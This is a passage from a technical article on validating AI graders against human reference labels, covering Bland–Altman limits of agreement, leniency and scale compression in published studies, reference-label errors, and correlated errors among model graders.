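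The peak flow data show how large the answer-specific part can be, because everyone used each meter twice. The differences between a person's two readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 l/min on the large meter and 28.2 on the mini. Squaring these figures and halving the results gives the random error variance of a single reading, which is 233 for the large meter and 398 for the mini. Together they account for 631 of the total variance of 1,505. The remaining 58% comes from consistent differences between the meters for particular people, though with only 17 people this estimate is rough.

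The limits of agreement reflect noise in the labels and the grader's consistent errors on particular answers, as well as the grader's precision. A grader at temperature zero may therefore give identical scores every time and still have wide limits. If the differences between grader and labels have a standard deviation of 5 points, the random errors could have a standard deviation of 3 points for the grader and 4 for the labels, or the reverse. Having the grader score the same answers repeatedly would show which, provided that the grader and labels don't consistently disagree on particular answers. If they might, the developer also needs repeat labels.

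## What Bland–Altman comparisons of AI and human graders have found

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 applied Bland–Altman analysis to AI graders, on material ranging from conference abstracts to dental X-rays. Most of the AI graders gave higher average marks than human graders. For single answers, the scatter around this average difference was a larger problem than the difference itself. These papers are not a systematic sample, so the counts below apply only to them.

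### Small mean differences with wide limits

In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had three models score 160 abstracts from a research retreat at a children's hospital. Two reviewers from a group of 14 senior researchers also scored each abstract, using the same rubric of seven criteria rated from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues then compared each model's average score across the criteria with the two reviewers' average.

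*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and expert evaluation in endodontic education* (Alpay, Darafarin and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's scores with a specialist's on X-rays of 32 root canal treatments done by dental students. GPT-4o scored each treatment from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The specialist, who had ten years' experience, provided the reference labels.

In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 1,423 published studies on a quality checklist with a maximum of 18 points. The reference scores came from earlier literature reviews, in which two people had nearly always rated each study independently and then agreed on a score.

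In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rated how relevant text passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3. Human experts had labelled more than 22,000 query–passage pairs.

The differences in the table are the AI grader's score minus the human graders'. For the X-rays, the table shows the criteria with the smallest and largest mean differences.

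| Material and scale | Grader | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, 1–5 | ChatGPT-5 | +0.24 | −0.99 to 1.47 |
| Abstracts, 1–5 | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.42 | −0.94 to 1.78 |
| Abstracts, 1–5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.02 | −1.13 to 1.08 |
| Education studies, up to 18 | GPT-5 | −0.14 | about −3.2 to 3.0 |
| Education studies, up to 18 | Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.53 | about −2.5 to 3.6 |
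| Education studies, up to 18 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.93 | about −1.8 to 3.6 |
| X-rays, homogeneity, 1–5 | GPT-4o | +0.21 | −1.99 to 2.40 |
| X-rays, procedural errors, 1–5 | GPT-4o | +1.58 | −1.60 to 4.76 |
| Search passages, 0–3 | GPT-4 | about +0.28 | −1.62 to 2.10 |

Two sets of figures needed some work. Aldalou and colleagues draw the limits in their plots but do not print them. Their other statistics are enough to reconstruct them, including the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a type of reliability coefficient:

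covariance = ICC × (average of the two variances + half the squared mean difference)

variance of differences = grader's variance + people's variance − 2 × covariance

The standard deviation was 1.75 for Gemini's scores and 2.00 for human scores, and the ICC was 0.65. The covariance is therefore 0.65 × (3.53 + 0.43) = 2.58, and the variance of the differences is 3.06 + 4.00 − 5.15 = 1.91. This gives a standard deviation of 1.38 for the differences and limits of agreement of 0.93 ± 2.7. The calculation assumes the ICC refers to single scores, which fits the effect size the paper reports for Gemini.

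For the search passages, Rahmani and colleagues report a bias of about 0.28, with GPT-4 more lenient than people, and limits of agreement of −2.1 to 1.62. The mean difference lies midway between the limits, which is −0.24 here. The plot must therefore show people's scores minus GPT-4's, and the reported bias is missing a minus sign. They call the same figure a "small negative bias" in their next sentence. Rounding may explain the gap between 0.24 and 0.28. The table reverses the signs to match the other rows.

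In every row, the mean difference is smaller than the distance from it to either limit of agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no average bias on the abstracts, yet an abstract that the reviewers rated 3.5 could get a score from about 2.4 to 4.6. GPT-5 scored the education studies an average of 0.14 points lower than people did, but its limits are about three points either side of that average. If people's scores are roughly normally distributed, three points separate an average study from one in the top 7%.

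Correcting for average leniency would therefore do little to improve single scores. Gemini 3 Pro, the most lenient grader of the abstracts, had a typical (root-mean-square) difference from the reviewers of 0.81 points. Subtracting its average leniency of 0.42 points from all its scores would reduce this only to 0.69.

Liu and colleagues describe the three mean differences as "acceptable or negligible". They suggest using the models as extra reviewers, or to screen out weak submissions before people read the rest. The first use is better supported by the limits of agreement, because averaging a model's score with two human scores reduces the effect of its errors, while screening relies on the model's score alone.

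Alpay and colleagues conclude more cautiously that GPT-4o and the specialist are not interchangeable. One of their limits of agreement is a difference of 4.76, but two scores from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4. The differences also cannot be normally distributed, because their mean is 1.58 on a five-point scale. The conclusion still holds, because GPT-4o's scores were most generous on the criterion for mistakes such as perforating the root.

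### How often the graders were lenient

Six of the seven papers report whether the AI graders gave higher or lower marks than people. These six papers tested 15 graders, counting a model once for each paper it appears in. On average, nine gave higher marks than people, five gave lower marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about the same.

Three of the nine lenient graders come from a very small test. In *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write eight answers to a question about choosing spectacles. One human grader gave the answers a median mark of 62.5%, while GPT-3.5 gave 77.5%, GPT-4 gave 70% and o1 gave 75%. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harming users may make them less likely to give low marks, but they did not test this.

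Two studies that did not use Bland–Altman analysis also found that AI graders were lenient. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on how office workers use AI, used GPT-4o-mini to grade business documents. Eight trained raters, working in pairs, then graded 96 of them. The model's scores were 4.9 points higher on average, on scales with a maximum of 20 or 22. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI graders' scores for replies to people seeking support with those of three psychiatrically trained experts, and reports "systematic inflation" by the AI graders.

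*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) covers four of the five strict graders. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 short answers from a university exam on typed computer commands, with questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 marked the same answers. On average, the models marked 0.057 to 0.093 points lower than the instructors without the instructors' rubric, and 0.014 to 0.051 points lower with it.

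The prompt's instructions to be "rigorous" and to penalise syntax errors and omissions may explain some of this strictness. The models also graded each answer in isolation, and they marked students down for file names that differed from the reference solution, even when the students had correctly created those files in an earlier question.

The type of task may also matter. The lenient graders mostly judged the quality of longer work, while the exam graders compared short answers with a correct solution. The strict grader in *Beyond Case Law* also had official answers for comparison. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the prompts also differed.

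Farach and colleagues needed the grader only to compare two experimental groups. They found no significant difference in its leniency between the groups, so the comparison could still be fair. But with only 48 documents for each task, the check could have missed a moderate difference. The grader also gave higher scores to longer documents, and one group wrote much longer ones. Adjusting for length reduced the gap between the groups on the first task from 4.96 to 3.34 points.

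### Generous to weak answers, strict with strong ones

Aldalou and colleagues tested for proportional bias and found a significant trend only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reconstructed slope is −0.15, so Gemini scored studies three points below average about 1.4 points higher than people did, and studies three points above average about 0.5 points higher.

Gemini's trend arose because its scores varied less than people's. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 varied almost exactly as much as people's (standard deviations of 2.02 and 2.00), so their plots would be nearly flat even if the models were lenient toward weak studies.

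Aldalou and colleagues also report that Gemini rated the better studies less favourably than people did. On the reconstructed line, Gemini would score below the human graders only beyond the top of the scale. The pattern does appear when the differences are plotted against the human scores, but errors in those scores tilt such a plot. GPT-5 would also appear to overrate weak studies on that plot, with a slope of about −0.30.

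In the optometry test, the AI graders and the human marker differed most on the weakest answers. The human marker's lowest mark was 45%, while GPT-3.5 gave no mark below 70% and the other two models gave none below 60%. The test had eight answers and one human marker, so a couple of unusually harsh human marks could produce the same pattern.

Rahmani and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 and people gave each relevance label. GPT-4 gave fewer 0s and more 1s (weakly relevant) than people did, and slightly fewer 3s (perfectly relevant).

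The exam provides the best evidence, even though its graders were strict on average. An instructor gave zero to about 350 answers and full marks to about 557. With the rubric, the four models gave fewer of both:

| Grader | Zeros | Full marks | Average final grade (out of 10) | Students failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 350 | 557 | 5.41 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 327 | 452 | 5.39 | 41.4% |
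| GLM 5 | 312 | 402 | 5.00 | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 367 | 5.05 | 47.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 213 | 381 | 5.40 | 37.9% |

Random error in the labels cannot explain much of this, because the instructors' marks differed from one another by only 0.028 points on average. All four models gave some credit to answers instructors thought worthless and withheld some from answers instructors thought perfect. With GPT 5.2, these two tendencies nearly cancelled out in the average grade, but the failure rate was 4.6 percentage points lower.

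If other graders also squeeze marks towards the middle, they will look lenient on a set of mostly weak answers and strict on a set of mostly strong ones.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the size of the difference between AI and reviewer scores changed with the average score. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the reviewers slightly more on strong abstracts, which Liu and colleagues partly attribute to scores having less room to differ at the top of the scale. Because the test ignored the sign of the difference, it cannot show whether the models were generous to weak abstracts.

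### What correlations and ICCs showed for the same data

The ICCs for the education studies were 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.65 for Gemini, which Aldalou and colleagues call "substantial and similar". But Gemini scored the studies 1.07 points higher than GPT-5 on average, more than half the standard deviation of people's scores. A constant bias lowers this version of the ICC, but only slightly when the studies vary a lot. Without its bias, Gemini's ICC would have been 0.73, the highest of the three.

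Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues used a version that ignores constant bias and found values of 0.84 to 0.89 with the rubric. They argue that anyone can correct a constant offset by adding it back. But the offset isn't constant. The models already score answers that deserve zero too high, and adding points to every score would increase that error.

They also conclude that agreement falls as questions get harder, and that teachers should mark the hardest ones themselves. Their ICCs only partly support this. Three of the four models agreed most with the rubric on the easiest questions, but Claude and GLM agreed better with the instructors on the hardest of the four difficulty levels than on the second easiest.

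An ICC can also make a biased grader look as good as a person. In Farach and colleagues' experiment, the ICC was 0.56 between GPT-4o-mini and the human raters and 0.47 between the raters themselves, even though GPT-4o-mini's scores were almost five points higher than the raters'.

Some ICCs describe averaged scores rather than single scores. Liu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.50 for ChatGPT and the reviewers. If that is for the average of three scores, as their power calculation suggests, the ICC for a single score is 0.25. Badawi and colleagues average each system's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC, so their result measures how well a grader compares whole systems, not how well it scores a single reply.

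For the X-rays, the ICCs of 0.36 to 0.45 supported the same conclusion as the wide limits of agreement, but the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with each other. The correlation for procedural errors is 0.24 in one table, while the average over 1,000 random resamples of the same data is −0.04 in another.

Repeated runs of a model can agree with each other without agreeing with human graders. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models score 122 case summaries by medical students, five times under each of four prompts. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same scores on every run (ICC 1.00), but only 59% of them matched the experts' scores. The small model Mistral 7B had an ICC of 0.88 with that prompt for the average of five runs, which corresponds to about 0.59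 for a single run.

Stadler and colleagues reported the share of exact matches on their two- and three-point scales and counted the scores that were one or two points too high or too low. They did not use a Bland–Altman plot.

### What the papers leave out

| Reported in the paper | Papers, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Acceptable difference set in advance | 0 |
| Confidence intervals for the limits | 0 |
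| Repeat marks by the same person | 0 |
| Agreement between different people | 2 |
| Limits of agreement printed as numbers | 3 |

The seventh paper, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, also concerns search results, with 43 queries in one dataset and 54 in another. Unusually, its Bland–Altman plots show agreement coefficients for each query rather than relevance labels. Mohtadi and Demartini use them to argue that disagreement between GPT-4o and people is concentrated among groups of closely related queries and documents. The plots cannot show whether GPT-4o is lenient, or how much its label for a passage might differ from a person's.

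When a study doesn't state how large a difference is acceptable, readers cannot tell whether a grader passed. A conference that can tolerate a difference of half a point should reject all three graders of the abstracts, while one that can tolerate two points could accept them all. Liu and colleagues call the mean differences "acceptable" but state no threshold.

Some papers rely on significance tests instead. Yoshioka and colleagues report that marks from GPT-4 and o1 did not differ significantly from the human grader's. Yet o1's median was 12.5 points higher, and a test on only eight answers can easily fail to detect a difference that large. With 1,423 studies, GPT-5's difference of 0.14 points was statistically significant, although it would rarely matter on an 18-point scale.

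The studies report no confidence intervals for their limits of agreement. For the abstracts, intervals would not change the conclusion, because each limit is uncertain by less than 0.2 points by the usual approximation. For the 32 X-rays, the uncertainty is between half a point and a full point, depending on the criterion. For the eight optometry answers, it is about 1.4 standard deviations, and the limits themselves lie only 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so they are almost useless for predicting agreement on other answers.

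The search labels cover only 82 queries and the exam answers only 16 questions, so intervals for those two studies would also have to account for the grouping of labels by query and answers by question.

The studies include no repeat marks by the same person, so nobody can tell how much of the scatter comes from the AI grader. Marks from different people help somewhat. The reviewers of the abstracts agreed poorly to moderately, with ICCs between 0.15 and 0.55, so much of the scatter in that comparison may come from the human reviewers. On the exam, by contrast, the models' marks with the rubric differed from the instructors' by 0.10 to 0.13 points on average, about four times the difference between instructors, so most of that disagreement comes from the models.

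For the X-rays and the optometry answers, a single person supplied every label, so no such comparison is possible.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues explain the limits of agreement in their methods but print only mean differences. The mean difference closest to zero was −0.014, for Gemini with the rubric, but the mean absolute difference for the same setup was 0.10 points. The standard deviation of the differences can't be much smaller than 0.10, so the limits must be at least about ±0.19, on an exam where some questions are worth 0.25. They are probably wider, because that minimum requires every difference to be the same size, and the differences were likely smaller on the many answers that clearly deserved zero or full marks.

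## What errors in the reference labels do to the results

Errors in the reference labels cause some of the scatter in the studies above, and they can make a good grader fail validation or a bad one pass.

### A model with two sets of errors

Write each score as the true score plus a bias, which is the same for every answer, and an error, which varies between answers and averages zero:

grader's score = true score + b_J + e_J

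label = true score + b_R + e_R

J stands for the grader (or judge) and R for the reference. The errors include both random scatter and consistent misjudgements of particular answers. The true score cancels in the differences and the errors average out, so the mean difference estimates b_J − b_R, as in Bland–Altman analysis. The spread of the differences depends on both sets of errors and on how they are related:

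variance of differences = σ_J² + σ_R² − 2cov

Here σ_J and σ_R are the standard deviations of the grader's errors and the labels' errors. The covariance of the errors, cov, equals ρσ_Jσ_R, where ρ is their correlation. The covariance is positive when the grader and the labels tend to be wrong on the same answers in the same direction. Because it is subtracted, shared errors narrow the limits of agreement.

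Suppose the labels' errors have a standard deviation of 8 points out of 100, and neither side has any bias.

| Grader | σ_J | ρ | Standard deviation of differences | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | – | 8.0 | ±15.7 |
| Small independent errors | 4 | 0 | 8.9 | ±17.5 |
| Large errors, partly shared | 8 | 0.5 | 8.0 | ±15.7 |
| Large errors, mostly shared | 8 | 0.8 | 5.1 | ±9.9 |

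The perfect grader has the same limits of agreement as one whose errors are as large as the labels' own, and we cannot distinguish the two from the differences. The grader with errors of 4 points looks worse than both. Bland and Altman warned about this problem with variable old methods, and added that it is worse when both methods vary.

With an acceptable difference of 10 points, only the grader in the last row passes. For a given correlation ρ between the grader's errors and the labels' errors, the variance of the differences is smallest when σ_J = ρσ_R, where it equals σ_R²(1 − ρ²). The limits can therefore fall within ±10 only if ρ is at least 0.77, so a grader whose errors are independent of the labels' errors fails however accurate it is.

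The correlation between the two sets of scores is also a poor guide to a grader's accuracy. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 0.88 for the perfect grader and 0.85 for the one with small independent errors, but 0.89 and 0.96 for the two with large shared errors.

### Wrong pass/fail labels

For pass/fail verdicts, let g be the share of answers the grader gets wrong, l the share with a wrong label, and s the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones always match, so:

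agreement = 1 − g − l + 2s

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader agrees with 90% of them. A grader that is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the errors in the labels, agrees with 86%, because the grader and the label are both right on 85.5% of answers and both wrong on 0.5%. A grader that is right only 90% of the time, but repeats every mistake in the labels, agrees with 100%.

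For the 95% accurate grader, label errors cause 9.5 of the 14 percentage points of disagreement, about two-thirds, and the grader's own mistakes cause the other 4.5. Label errors make up a larger share of the disagreements when the grader is more accurate.

Wrong reference labels distort the measured error rate most for the rarer verdict. In the study by Jain and colleagues, experts marked only about 7.5% of the feedback on student programs as invalid. Suppose they mislabelled 3% of the valid feedback and 3% of the invalid. More than a third of the items marked invalid would then be valid, and a perfect grader would reject only 62% of the items marked invalid. Errors on this scale can't explain why most graders in that study rejected less than 25% of those items, but they could make a good grader look lenient.

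### The precedent of cardiac output monitoring

Clinicians had the same problem when they tested devices that measure cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. The usual reference is thermodilution, in which a clinician injects cold fluid through a catheter and calculates the flow from the temperature change downstream. Its readings vary, so clinicians usually average several.

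In 1999 Critchley and Critchley proposed accepting or rejecting new devices by their percentage error, which is the distance from the mean difference to either limit of agreement, divided by the average cardiac output. They assumed that thermodilution is precise to within ±20% (two standard deviations) and required new devices to be equally precise. If the two methods' errors are independent, the percentage error should then be at most √(20² + 20²), or 28.3%. Many researchers round this up to 30%.

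The rule goes wrong when the reference is more or less precise than ±20%. *Bench-to-bedside review* (Cecconi, Rhodes and colleagues, 2009) shows this with an example of 20 patients. The new device had a percentage error of about 30%, which seems just good enough. But the reference values were averages of four readings, with a precision of ±9%. The device's own precision was therefore √(30² − 9²), or ±29%, more than three times worse than the reference's and well outside the ±20% the rule is meant to ensure. With a single reference reading per patient (±18%), the same device would have failed, with a percentage error of 34%.

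Whether an AI grader passes can depend on how many raters' scores are averaged to make the reference labels. If the grader and the raters all make independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the grader's 95% limits of agreement are ±22.2 points against one rater and ±17.5 points against the mean of four. With an acceptable difference of 20 points, the grader fails against one rater but passes against the mean of four.

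Cecconi and colleagues recommend setting a target for the new method's precision in advance, measuring the reference's precision within the study, and calculating the new method's precision from the two. Using a published figure for the reference is risky because published figures vary. The review *Accuracy and precision of non-invasive cardiac output monitoring by electrical cardiometry* lists precisions of 6.4%, 8.4% and 16.2% for intermittent thermodilution. Researchers also define precision differently. *A prospective study to evaluate the accuracy of pulse power analysis* gives the precision behind the 30% rule as about 10% because it uses one standard deviation instead of two.

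Another remedy is to average several raters' labels until the reference's error hardly matters. *Metrology part 2* suggests that the error of the averaged reference should be at most a quarter of the tested method's. The limits of agreement are then only about 3% too wide. A more accurate grader therefore needs more raters. If each rater has independent errors of 8 points, validating a grader with errors of 8 points takes 16 raters per answer. Validating a grader with errors of 4 points takes 64, because the averaged label may have an error of at most 1 point.

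Averaging does not reduce bias in the reference. *Indirect Calorimetry Overestimates Oxygen Consumption in Young Children* examined a different reference method, which calculates cardiac output from oxygen consumption. The measured consumption was 14.7% higher than a value calculated from blood flow, which would raise an average cardiac output of 1.28 litres per minute by 0.19. A device that gave correct readings would then appear to read too low, and according to the study, such a reference could disqualify good new methods. Both methods are imperfect, so some of the 14.7% difference may come from error in the blood-flow calculation.

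### How many benchmark labels are wrong

Several recent audits have counted errors in the answer keys and labels of AI benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) checks two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) covers difficult images, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) covers scanned documents from litigation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, includes an audit of the benchmarks used to test it.

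| Benchmark | Audit | Items with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow, database queries | Jin and colleagues | 62.8% of 121 |
| BIRD Mini-Dev, database queries | Jin and colleagues | 52.8% of 498 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images | *Hard or Mislabeled?* | about 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 16 of 99 |
| RVL-CDIP test set, scanned documents | *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* | 11.8%, including unsure labels |
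| Arabic benchmarks | *Jais 3* | 5.3% of 69,168 |

These rates are not directly comparable. The figures for database queries include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers, and only about half of the items removed in the Arabic audit were removed because of an incorrect answer key. Benchmark builders who collect items that models get wrong also collect mislabelled items, which helps explain the high rate for ImageNet-Hard. On that benchmark, the five most accurate models made 42% to 48% of their errors on images that the audit had flagged as mislabelled.

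Label errors on this scale can change which system appears best. Jin and colleagues corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and retested 16 AI agents on them. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first, and other agents moved by up to nine places. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. Rankings on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with those on the full benchmark, so the small sample is unlikely to be the main cause of these changes.

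The benchmarks that developers use to test AI graders also contain label errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. In four of these, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the task is to pick the best response. For each item, they fitted one curve in which stronger models are more likely to choose the labelled answer and another in which they are less likely to. If the second curve fits better, the label is suspect.

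They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they analysed. The rate was 1% to 3% in the mathematics parts of RM-Bench but 32% in its hardest chat part, where the "better" response is deliberately brief and the "worse" one is detailed but contains planted errors, which can matter less than the brevity. In one flagged item from another benchmark, the preferred answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

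GPT-5.4, drawing on several models' opinions, judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Land and Bikel acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may share biases with the models they tested, and that their method can't tell a wrong label from a plausible mistake that most strong models make.

Automatic checks can also miss errors. The audit of scanned documents took seven annotators about two years. A standard error detector, which flags labels that a trained model gives a low probability, estimated an error rate of only 2% to 6% on the same pages and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. The detector had learned from the labels it was checking, so it treated recurring errors as correct.

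### Errors that AI graders share with one another

If language models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement between a grader and labels that another model helped produce is weak evidence that either is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

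Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, because the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the marker. A grader's false-accept rate can therefore differ between systems, depending on how many mistakes it shares with each.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors among graders in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose between two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, and each matched the label 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Five small open-weight models matched the label only about two-thirds of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at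 0.20.

Wrong labels could produce much of that pattern, because when a label is wrong, all the graders that judge the pair correctly count as mistaken together. If two graders have independent error rates g₁ and g₂, and a share l of the labels is wrong, the covariance between their apparent errors is:

l(1 − l)(1 − 2g₁)(1 − 2g₂)

Suppose strong graders are wrong on 5% of pairs, weak graders on 35%, and the reference labels on 4%. The apparent errors of two strong graders then have a correlation of 0.40, even though their real errors are unrelated. The correlation is 0.08 between a strong and a weak grader, and 0.01 between two weak ones. Hossain and colleagues observed correlations of 0.42 between strong graders from different companies, including some Gemini models, and 0.07 between strong and weak graders.

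An error rate of 4% is plausible for these labels, since Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the items they analysed in RewardBench 2. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of them at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used the small models, for which the formula also predicts little change. The correlation of 0.20 between small models can't come mainly from wrong labels, so those models probably share errors. To find out whether the strong graders do too, someone would have to recheck the pairs on which they all disagreed with the label.

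More reliable reference labels give stronger evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people, which has little random error unless they were almost evenly split. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

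Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 graders, this gives 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from models answering "contradiction" too readily, which suggests a shared tendency rather than nine separate mistakes. People disagreed widely on some of the items, though, so part of the "error" may be a defensible minority opinion.

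Using the same model with several prompts adds even less. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, the average correlation between graders' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its panel of 21 graders was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Majority vote among models is also a poor way to correct labels. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. An automated verifier found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. Replacing the key with the models' most common answer would have introduced nearly three errors for each one it fixed.

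### How graders come to share the labels' errors

Some gold labels come from language models. Land and Bikel report that two models judged the accuracy of each response in the factuality part of RewardBench 2, and the benchmark's developers kept only the cases where both agreed. This removes many items where a new grader might disagree with the label, but keeps any mistake that both models made. For a code-quality benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores did the other 39. The paper states this and declines to call the result "expert human labels".

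People can also pass on a model's errors if they see its label before giving their own. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and their labels matched the model's more closely than the labels of people who worked unaided. Using the assisted labels as the reference significantly raised the models' measured performance.

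The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would have missed, but we can't check because the task is subjective. Even if they did, the higher score can't count as independent support for the model. The suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they had an extra question to answer. People felt more confident in their labels when they had the suggestions. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends collecting a separate test set from people who have not seen the machine's answer.

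Label errors can also affect graders through training. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that graders trained on human ratings inherit the biases in those ratings. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, chose the labelled answer in 78% of the items whose labels they had flagged as suspect, compared with 38% for similar graders. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, repeating wrong labels raised its score, as it did for the pass/fail grader that agreed with 100% of the labels.

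A wrong answer key can mislead both the grader and the human labellers. Developers often put the correct answer in the grader's prompt, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that this helps on questions with a single answer. If the labellers use the same key and it is wrong, a grader that follows it will repeat the error but still match the labels, while a grader that ignores it may be marked wrong for a correct judgement.

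*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in different reference answers and found that graders often ignored them and relied on their own knowledge. This protects against a wrong reference answer only when the grader knows the right one. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), graders first answered each question themselves and used their own answer as the reference. They became better at marking questions they had answered correctly and worse at marking the others, where they could penalise correct answers.

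### Which conclusions survive random label errors

If the label errors average zero and are independent of the grader's errors, the mean difference between grader and labels still estimates the grader's bias, but less precisely. When the errors have standard deviations of 8 points in the labels and 4 in the grader, the 95% interval for the bias is ±1.8 points with 100 labelled answers and ±0.6 with 1,000. Label errors don't affect estimates of repeatability and reproducibility, because those estimates don't use labels.

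Errors in the reference labels rule out a single limit of acceptance, as the cardiac output rule showed. They also make rankings of graders by their limits of agreement unreliable. Two graders with independent errors of 2 and 4 points have limits of ±16.2 and ±17.5 against these labels. The second grader's error is twice the first's, but its limits are only 8% wider, so a small validation set could easily reverse the order. If one grader shares the labels' errors, the order can be wrong however many answers the developer collects.

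With pass/fail labels, even the estimate of bias is wrong, because the label errors don't generally average to zero. An error can only turn a true pass into a fail or a true fail into a pass. If 80% of answers truly pass and 10% of each group have the wrong label, the labels show a pass rate of 74%, so a perfect grader appears 6 percentage points too generous. With equal error rates in the two groups, the errors cancel only if half the answers truly pass. Numerical scales have a similar problem at their ends, since any error in the label for an answer that deserves full marks makes the label too low.

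Corrections such as Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference carry any bias in the labels into the corrected pass rate. In the earlier example, people passed half of 200 answers and PPI++ gave a pass rate of 51.6%, with an interval from 45.9% to 57.3%. If those people had wrongly passed 10% of the failing answers and made no other mistakes, a labelled pass rate of 50% would mean a true rate of 44.4%, which lies outside the interval. More labels from the same people would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

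This bias matters most when developers test the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can more than halve the number of true labels needed. The proof assumes those labels are correct.

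## Estimating the grader's own error when the labels contain error

Differences between a grader and the reference labels reflect errors in both. Developers can often separate these errors by collecting more than one label per answer or having experts recheck some answers. The main methods need different data and estimate different things.

| Method | Data needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
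| Repeated labels | Two people's labels for each answer | Grader's error in points |
| Grubbs's estimator | The same two labellers on every answer | Errors of the grader and of each labeller |
| PRMSE | Two labels on about 1,000 answers | How well the grader predicts true scores |
| Deming regression | One label per answer and the ratio of the error variances | Whether the grader compresses the scale |
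| Taffé's method | About 10 to 15 labels per answer | Bias and error along the scale |
| Latent class models | Verdicts from three raters, or from two raters on two groups of answers | False-accept and false-reject rates |
| Expert adjudication | Expert verdicts on disagreements and on a sample of agreements | False-accept and false-reject rates |

The statistical methods normally assume conditional independence. This means that among answers with the same true score, one rater's error on an answer gives no information about another rater's error on it. The raters include the AI grader.

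### Repeated labels

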